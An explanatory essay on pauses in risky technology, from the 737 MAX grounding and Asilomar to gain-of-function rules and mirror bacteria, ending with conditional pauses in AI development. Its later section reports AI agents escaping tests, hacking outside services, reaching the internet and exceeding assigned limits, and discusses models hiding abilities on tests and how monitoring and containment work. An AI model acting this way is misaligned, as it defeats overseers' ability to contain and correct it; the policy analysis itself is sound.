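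The grounding of the 737 Max was the longest of any jetliner in American history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). By the end, Boeing had built about 450 jets it couldn't deliver, as *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (Business Traveler USA, 2020) reported. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. Passengers lost much less, because they could take other planes, and from March 2020 the pandemic emptied many flights anyway.

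Few people now dispute that regulators were right to ground the MAX, but it is harder to explain why they waited for a second crash. After the first, the FAA warned pilots about the fault and Boeing began work on new software, while the planes kept flying. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The case for a grounding already met the first three conditions before the second crash, because the route to harm was largely known, a plan existed, and the plan would take months.

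The dispute would have been over the fourth condition. The FAA's estimate covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over some 45 years. If the risk were the same for every aircraft in every year, the roughly 350 then in service would have had little more than a 1% chance of another crash within six months. Keeping them flying could look reasonable at that risk. But the second crash came about three months after the estimate and killed 157 people, so the estimate was probably far too low. Regulators who correctly identify a risk can still make the wrong decision if they underestimate its probability.

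The grounding also fixed only what investigators had examined. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, and the first of these flew again within three weeks.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. Some biologists worried that a harmless-looking experiment might give a common microbe the ability to cause cancer or resist antibiotics.

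The risk from recombinant DNA was largely hypothetical. People could describe how new DNA might spread, but nobody had observed any harm or knew which combinations, if any, would be dangerous. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists to discuss the problem. Their open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards and somebody had worked out how to contain them. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed".

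About 150 scientists and several lawyers attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the statement they published that June, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the central question was whether the pause should end. They decided that most of the work could resume with safeguards, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous to do.

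Containment was a general-purpose defence that let researchers proceed without knowing which experiments were harmful. They matched the strength of the precautions to their best guess about the hazard. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Many experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would do little harm even if the guess was wrong. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

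The moratorium lasted seven months, and biologists worked under provisional rules for another 16 months until the NIH issued its guidelines. Nobody measured how much harm the delay did, but it was probably small, because the letter covered only some experiments and the technique had no practical uses yet. The first medicine made with it, human insulin, reached American patients in the early 1980s.

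Over the following years, biologists tested the risks they had feared. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be made to cause an epidemic. Soon afterwards, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and continued for several years.

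James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter, but he argued at Asilomar for ending the moratorium and later regretted supporting it. With hindsight he was right that the danger was small, but the scientists didn't know that in 1974. Their decision resembles the earlier example of a government holding back DNA printers until a study is finished, because they had a definite way to learn more and accepted a short delay that ended with the conference.

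Other features of the case are hard to reproduce. Few laboratories could do the work, few companies were involved, and most of the scientists depended on public money. The organisers also largely kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but postponed those disputes. Some members of the public thought scientists had kept the decision to themselves. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for such work, imposed its own moratorium, which lasted about seven months.

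The guidelines remained in force after the fear that produced them had faded. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them after nearly 50 years. The new policy would cover all biological hazards, including many that don't involve recombinant DNA, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". Comments closed on 19 October.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

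Asilomar's method works less well when the purpose of an experiment is to study something dangerous. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. They hoped to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus itself might cause one.

In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt, and it lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government published new rules for work on H5N1 and other pathogens in February 2013, the month after the halt ended.

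The US government imposed the second pause after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples in 2014. On 17 October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. Research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability is usually called "gain of function". The NIH said it would keep to the pause until a public process of advice and consultation had finished, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two bird flu groups, told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult officials about those under way (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014). The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them.

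#### A clear route and a disputed probability

Both sides could describe how a laboratory worker might catch the altered virus and infect other people before anyone noticed, but they disagreed about how likely this was. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing this work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the other bird flu group, calculated a probability millions of times lower.

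They disagreed about the benefits too. Supporters said the experiments helped health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and helped developers choose vaccines. Critics answered that safer experiments could provide most of the same information.

The government used the pause to commission a long assessment of risks and benefits. Data on laboratory accidents were too poor to give reliable absolute probabilities, so the assessors mainly compared the altered viruses with natural ones. In 2016, the government's advisers concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals.

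No technical fix made the experiments safer during the pause. The pause was used to choose a procedure, which is legitimate if the existing one is bad, but this did not settle the argument about probability. The new procedure was then disputed too. The panel met in private, and in 2019 the public learned of its first approvals from a report in *Science*.

#### The order of May 2025

Concern about the origin of COVID-19, which investigators have not settled, led to calls for stricter rules. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes researchers who thought the effort misplaced and found the existing reviews slow and opaque. The government adopted a stricter policy in 2024 that was due to begin on 6 May 2025, but it never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research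 and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous.

The early September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The suspension reached well beyond altered flu viruses. Treatment Action Group (2025), an organisation that campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis. A senior NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The group, citing the *Washington Post*, says he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had judged safe. Many of the suspended studies were about how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system. The group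 opposes the suspensions. Nobody has calculated how much they delayed treatments, but tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a small delay to a useful drug could lead to many deaths.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) separates two categories. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. The definition covers work with a biological agent that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could also do serious harm to society. Research that only might meet the definition can go ahead if it passes these steps:

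1. The lead scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution weigh the risks and benefits.
2. They write a plan to make sure that the work doesn't become the prohibited kind.
3. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

The policy bans experiments in the prohibited category and sets no condition for resuming them. The plan in step 2 is meant only to prevent dangerous experiments, not to make them safe. This resembles the narrow ban that Crawford accepts without a plan. The policy also creates a conditional pause within each project. A scientist whose work may have become the prohibited kind must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

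The suspension of borderline projects ends on a different condition. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says officials will lift it once they have issued guidance and set up the review body. Anyone can check whether they have done so, but the condition depends on officials meeting their deadlines, not on anything the scientists do. Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged research as paused in mid-November 2026, about 18 months after the order.

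#### Who draws the line

Scientists who want tighter control disagree about the new policy. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of this research, welcomed it. He particularly liked the separate review of borderline cases, because no list can anticipate every experiment (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Lipsitch was less sure, saying that the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). In the same article, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall says she thinks the policy is intended to discourage infectious disease research in general.

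The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) would rather the government paid for safer facilities and better training. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that prohibiting research into disease is itself a risk. In Infection Control Today (2026), an expert asked what gap the new review body would fill and who would choose its members.

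Much of the trouble comes from the term "gain of function," which mostly describes research that isn't dangerous. About 20,000 papers in a large medical database use the term in their title or abstract, but a review reported in *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) found that only 15 of them describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for dangerous work. Inspectors who relied on the term to identify dangerous work would therefore be wrong almost every time. Objective, published criteria would have been useful before the suspensions began. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt them so that different reviewers reach the same decision.

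The policy covers only research that receives federal money, so the work could also move to private funders or other countries. Officials say they need new legislation to stop privately funded work, and so far they can only encourage other countries to stop theirs.

The same presidential order called for new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a measure that closely resembles the DNA printer example. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, scientists with NIH funding have until 13 July 2027 to start buying DNA only from suppliers that follow these rules, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for benchtop DNA synthesis machines. The government didn't stop sales of the machines while it developed the rules. It is using its funding to favour suppliers that screen, so the measure slows only purchases from suppliers that don't screen.

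### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules found in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that building one isn't technically feasible today and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away.

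In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should take that last step. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concern. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right glove. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without triggering their normal defences, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species.

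This risk does well on the earlier tests of specificity because the route to harm is clear and the trigger would be a mirror cell that can live and reproduce. Some of the evidence is experimental. Mirror-image proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, which also makes them attractive as medicines, according to BBC Science Focus. The weakest step in the argument is survival outside a laboratory, where a mirror bacterium would find relatively little food it could use. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that a lack of predators might let it spread anyway.

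The decisive experiment would be to build a mirror organism, but that might cause the disaster the experiment was meant to test for. Researchers can study separate mirror molecules safely, but a series of reassuring results would not show how a whole organism behaves. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still calls mirror life hypothetical and attributes the warning to "some scientists".

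#### A halt with no plan to end it

The group proposed that nobody build mirror bacteria unless strong evidence appears that they would be safe. The proposal has no mitigation plan behind it, and the survival test shows why it does not need one. A living mirror bacterium would remove almost no background risk, and chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without one. People would therefore lose very little by waiting, even for a long time, so the possibility of a large disaster is enough to justify not building it.

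A plan based on countermeasures might even be harmful, because preparing a full defence could require materials and knowledge that bring the organism closer to being created. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise the American government to treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies", meaning a limited backup.

#### What had been agreed by late 2026

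The strongest restraint so far is voluntary. Some of the scientists behind the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and The Biologist reports that the group believes nobody is now trying to build mirror bacteria. The July 2026 American policy on pathogen research counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as a dangerous outcome in a footnote, so federal agencies may not fund it. The ban doesn't cover private funding or other countries, and it doesn't apply to purely computational work unless that work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

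The rest has only been proposed. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, followed by regulation. Kalra and colleagues want governments to start work on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take long to complete. Scientists have discussed the subject at meetings in several countries. The fund that asked the National Academies for a workshop also organises meetings for the people who wrote the warning, so much of the discussion has not been independent of those people.

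Hardly anyone publicly argues for building a mirror bacterium, but people disagree about where restrictions should begin. Chemists who work on mirror-image medicines don't want rules about an organism that is still a long way off to stop useful research today. Carnegie accepts that regulating the enabling technologies needs more discussion, and the National Academies' workshop considered which milestones might need oversight.

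That question will get harder. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the United Nations concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. If the parts keep improving while only the final step is banned, that step will get shorter every year, which is a form of overhang. Governments could respond by restricting earlier steps, but each of those restrictions would impede more medical research than the ban on the organism does.

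### Comparing the four cases

| Question | Boeing 737 MAX | Recombinant DNA | Pathogen experiments | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the risk? | Two crashes with the same traceable fault | Largely hypothetical | Clear route, disputed probability | Clear mechanism, but no organism to test |
| What was the plan? | Correct the software and wiring, and retrain pilots | Assess the hazards and contain them | Write rules and appoint reviewers | Don't build them |
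| How did people use the time? | Redesign, testing and outside review | A conference and work on containment | Consultation, assessment and disputes over rules | Meetings and proposals for laws |
| How long did it last? | 20 months | 7 months | 12 months, then 38, then at least 18 | Since December 2024, with no end date |
| What did it cost? | More than $18 billion for Boeing | Probably little, though nobody measured it | Delayed research, including on tuberculosis | Very little so far |
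| What ended it? | Approved repairs and training | Agreement on safeguards | New rules in 2013 and 2017; the latest suspension awaits them | Nothing yet |
| How does it look now? | Justified but late | Reasonable, although the hazard proved small | Still disputed | Promising, but untested |

Several of these slowdowns lasted much longer than first expected. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and the grounding that Boeing expected to last a few weeks took 20 months. The White House gave its officials 120 days to replace the pathogen policy, and they took 441. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the exception, probably because its organisers tied it to a conference. Anyone who calculates whether a delay is worthwhile should therefore repeat the calculation for a delay several times as long.

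The cases seem to favour the middle position, since the MAX had the clearest danger, the most definite plan and the cleanest ending. But the MAX also had one manufacturer, regulators with the legal power to ground it, and passengers who could fly on other aircraft, and any of these could explain the result. Biologists ended the recombinant DNA moratorium quickly and peacefully without knowing whether the danger was real, so a slowdown evidently does not always need a specific risk to end well.

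More aviation cases would help separate these explanations. The FAA grounded the DC-10 for about five weeks in 1979 after a crash in Chicago, and ended the grounding once inspections and maintenance rules addressed a known cause. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 for about three months because batteries had overheated. Investigators had not found the root cause when the 787 returned to service, but Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that would contain a fire however it started. Containment thus worked for an aircraft with a poorly understood fault, as it had for bacteria with unknown hazards.

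There is also no comparison group of technologies that had similar risks but went ahead at full speed, so it is impossible to say how much harm these slowdowns prevented. No engineered bacterium caused an epidemic after Asilomar, but later experiments suggest that none would have without the moratorium either. The MAX grounding is easier to judge, because two crashes in less than five months give some idea of the harm that continued flights might have caused.

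Finally, these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary ones. People remember Asilomar because it ended well and the MAX because 346 people died. They rarely mention the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines. Histories are even less likely to include halts that nobody obeyed, or dangers that engineers fixed quietly without stopping anything. A complete list might make slowdowns look better or worse than these four do, but it would almost certainly include more long, forgotten restrictions like the one on strep A.

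## Conditions for stopping and resuming in AI development

Several of the slowdowns in biology and aviation overran, partly because people worked out how to end them only after they had begun. In a conditional pause, developers or regulators agree beforehand that a defined activity will stop if a stated danger sign appears, and will restart when stated protections are in place.

### Writing a conditional pause

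The maker of the DNA printer could write one in five parts, using the monthly permits that keep each machine running:

1. **A danger sign that people can test for.** Every three months, a hired team sends the printers 300 disguised virus genes. If the screening software lets even one through, the manufacturer withholds all permits.
2. **The protections required.** Engineers must find out why the software failed and correct it.
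3. **A judge.** A laboratory that earns nothing from printer sales runs the test and checks the correction.
4. **A review date.** If the printers are still idle after 60 days, the manufacturer, its customers and the government meet to decide whether to continue.
5. **A resume condition.** The manufacturer issues permits again once the software has caught 300 new disguised genes.

Screening software that misses 1% of the genes it should flag would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so catching all 300 is good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tries would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, so testing alone can rarely establish a very low risk. The rule also depends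 on the system behaving the same way in a test as in real use, which is a fair assumption for screening software but not for an AI that can recognise tests.

A danger sign for AI needs a margin as well, because models improve between tests. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and developers measure it every two months, it could grow by a factor of about 1.4 between measurements, so the danger sign should be set at no more than about 70% of the dangerous level.

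The parties must also decide whether the pause continues or lapses if the review ends without agreement. A pause that continues by default may never end, but if it lapses by default, anyone who wants to resume only has to wait.

### From the 2023 letter to responsible scaling policies

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause so that laboratories could write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It responded to a race between companies rather than to a specific danger found by testing. It said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable, but it gave no test for deciding this.

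The online debate of September 2023, in which Belrose argued against an early pause, also included a defence of conditional pauses. Under this proposal, developers would stop improving a model when standard tests showed it had become too risky, and would resume only after producing enough evidence that the harm wouldn't happen.

One defender said this could fail if an AI escaped during training or testing, before anyone acted on the results, or if it deliberately did badly on the tests to hide the danger sign. The defender thought either was very unlikely before a much simpler sign, such as a model passing 10 of the 12 tasks that testers then used to see whether an AI could copy itself and survive without help. An opponent replied that nobody knew how large the safety margin should be. The opponent argued that if abilities could jump quickly, AI might already have passed the point where it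 was safe to wait for a warning sign, which was a reason to pause at once.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an escape during testing can happen. It doesn't refute the defender's argument, because a sign as simple as the one proposed would probably have appeared much earlier, but no company had agreed to stop if it appeared.

Companies adopted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states what it will test for and which protections each level of ability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and pledged to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Supporters argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what should end it, and might as well write that into a policy. They also expected companies to give up possible future models more readily than products they were already selling.

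Critics found the early policies vague. Anthropic hadn't yet worked out which protections its most dangerous future models would need, so the most important condition for resuming was undefined. A company could also break its promise if it feared losing to a less careful competitor.

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four more companies joined later, and METR counted twelve that had published a policy. The policies it compared set conditions for halting development if a company's protections proved inadequate.

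Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an AI ability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Each has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development.

It is sensible to require that a risk be measurable, because a pause can't start reliably if it depends on a sign no one can measure. But this requirement excluded several of the abilities most closely tied to loss of control, which most worries people like Kokotajlo. OpenAI put acting alone for long periods, hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards on a separate list for further research, with no agreed point at which to stop.

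Companies also judge their own cases. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of their policies, Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and a trust that helps oversee the company. Google DeepMind uses internal councils, and OpenAI uses an advisory group that reports to its leaders and a board committee.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports and omits the earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor and the AI policy publication Transformer reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

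Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and it would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Its practical reasons were that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had shown little interest in regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements by itself.

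Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worrying. A fixed threshold at least creates a moment when everyone must decide whether to stop. He feared that without one, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Gan's models support part of Anthropic's reasoning, because in them restraint by the leader alone can raise the risk for the whole world. But leading AI companies are rarely far apart, so a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead will seldom apply. It gives the least protection in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. By 2026, the exception for races that critics had objected to in 2023 had become the normal case.

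### The pauses of 2026

Transformer headlined its article on the new policy "The end of voluntary pauses", but Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily paused some of their work that summer.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the first shutdown of training systems to 20 July. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks.

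The stop was narrow, and OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that research, other training and customer products continued. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's second pause began after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. This time the company stopped training and testing all its most capable models. Later that month it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned work during internal tests.

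Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Pause | Fault found | Fix named | Resume condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, announced in August | Agents escaped a test and attacked other companies | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | Safer environments and, for the largest run, evidence from smaller ones | Training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run began again on 28 August |
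| OpenAI: most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | No live internet access, software repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Company confident in additional safeguards | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its assigned limits | More safety work | OpenAI's own safety standards | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
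| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training, August | Models breached three organisations during tests | Alignment and security work | Anthropic's own judgment | Stop in riskier training lasted several weeks |

These pauses meet the first three of the four conditions fairly well. The faults had actually occurred, engineers could name repairs, and making those repairs required switching off or restricting the systems for a time. The cost also seems modest. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July attack probably cost $4–15 million, although delays to research may have cost OpenAI much more. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

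OpenAI's monitoring system now includes a small conditional pause. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are therefore expected to stop when in doubt, whereas in most of the company's larger decisions people have to make the case for stopping.

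#### What evidence ended them

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the restricted systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and engineers fixed the weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no route to the internet that its agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting them.

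This is useful evidence, because the attackers were as capable as the models the system has to contain. But the word "trivially" doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and fixing the flaws a search finds doesn't show how many it missed. OpenAI also cut frontier training off from the live internet, which reduces the need to find every flaw. The Chinese site ITHome (IT之家) reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

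Outsiders could not check OpenAI's decision to resume training before it took effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By contrast, Boeing could not return the 737 MAX to service until the FAA had approved the changes.

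OpenAI had used a more concrete test in July, before returning a different model to internal use. Engineers replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Any developer could use this method, and outsiders could repeat it if they had the records. But it checks only failures that somebody has already seen, which is the same limit Chen and colleagues found in their experiment.

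#### What crossing a threshold changed

The summer's main pauses began with incidents, but there was also one formal danger sign. OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, and confirmed it on 1 September. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules call for halting development at that level until the company specifies suitable safeguards.

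Specifying a safeguard is much easier than showing that it works, so the written rule was weaker than OpenAI's practice. In August the company kept many Astra projects on hold until engineers had moved them into more secure systems. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to ordinary subscribers with the protections built for Astra. Reaching the threshold was supposed to stop development, but by then it meant that a product had to meet certain requirements before launch. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, because a conditional pause should end when they do.

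### Safety cases as a resume condition

Three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published a more demanding proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, like those Calero wants from companies that seek a higher cap. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

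Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them in decisions to develop an AI as well as to release it. The harm in July occurred inside the developer's own systems, before any release, so it makes sense to apply them to each training run.

Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

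1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team must answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
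4. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time.
5. If a new discovery undermines the case, such as an unknown security flaw, the company begins pausing every affected run.

The company would also judge senior staff partly on safety, give auditors enough access to check the argument, and publish its findings after serious incidents.

This covers most parts of a conditional pause. It names danger signs and protections, and it requires a case that survives review before work resumes. The individual vetoes are probably its best feature. If each of three leaders had a 30% chance of blocking a dangerous run, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would block it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But they share an employer and much of their information, so the actual chance would be lower.

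The people who judge a safety case are the weak point, because everyone with a veto works for the company. Auditors can examine the case but apparently can't stop the run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI brings behaviour that nobody predicted. A well-written safety case can still rest on a false premise, and reviewers can't calculate the overall risk from failure rates that nobody has measured.

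By November, OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before staff can use it, and another before the public can. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

### Calls to slow the whole field

A company can pause a single training run after a fault, but some people want the whole industry to slow down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for this in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

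He named AI that improves AI as one risk, and said this was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to accept outside evaluators too.

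Companies can watch for the risk's trigger by measuring how much of their research AI does. But the steps mostly help people see the danger and agree on a speed. They could make a later pause possible, whereas the repairs OpenAI made in September provided protection directly. Judged by the four conditions, the essay makes a good case for building the means to slow down but a less complete case for any particular delay.

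OpenAI took a similar position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want the industry to set limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to require developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules.

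The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

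Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is a poor danger sign by itself. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from letting a model reason in steps. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its AI became much more capable. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

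InfoCom also reports that Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI a few hours before OpenAI's post. Anthropic had already decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Companies rarely announce a delay of fixed length without a specific fault behind it.

#### Opposition

The Trump administration rejects a general slowdown. Axios reported in September that Trump thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Later that month he said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he signed with six companies on 29 September is voluntary.

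Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product without being told to, but not that companies will keep doing so when a delay means losing to a rival, which is the problem Anthropic and OpenAI both describe.

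### Resuming too early

A company that pauses loses money and competitive position every day, and it decides for itself when to resume. It may bear only a small share of the harm from a mistake. If it would bear a tenth of the harm but receive all the profit from resuming, it would accept about ten times as much risk as a judge who counted everyone's losses.

Commercial pressure had shortened safety work before 2026. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be partly true, but automation doesn't help testers notice a kind of failure nobody has thought to test for.

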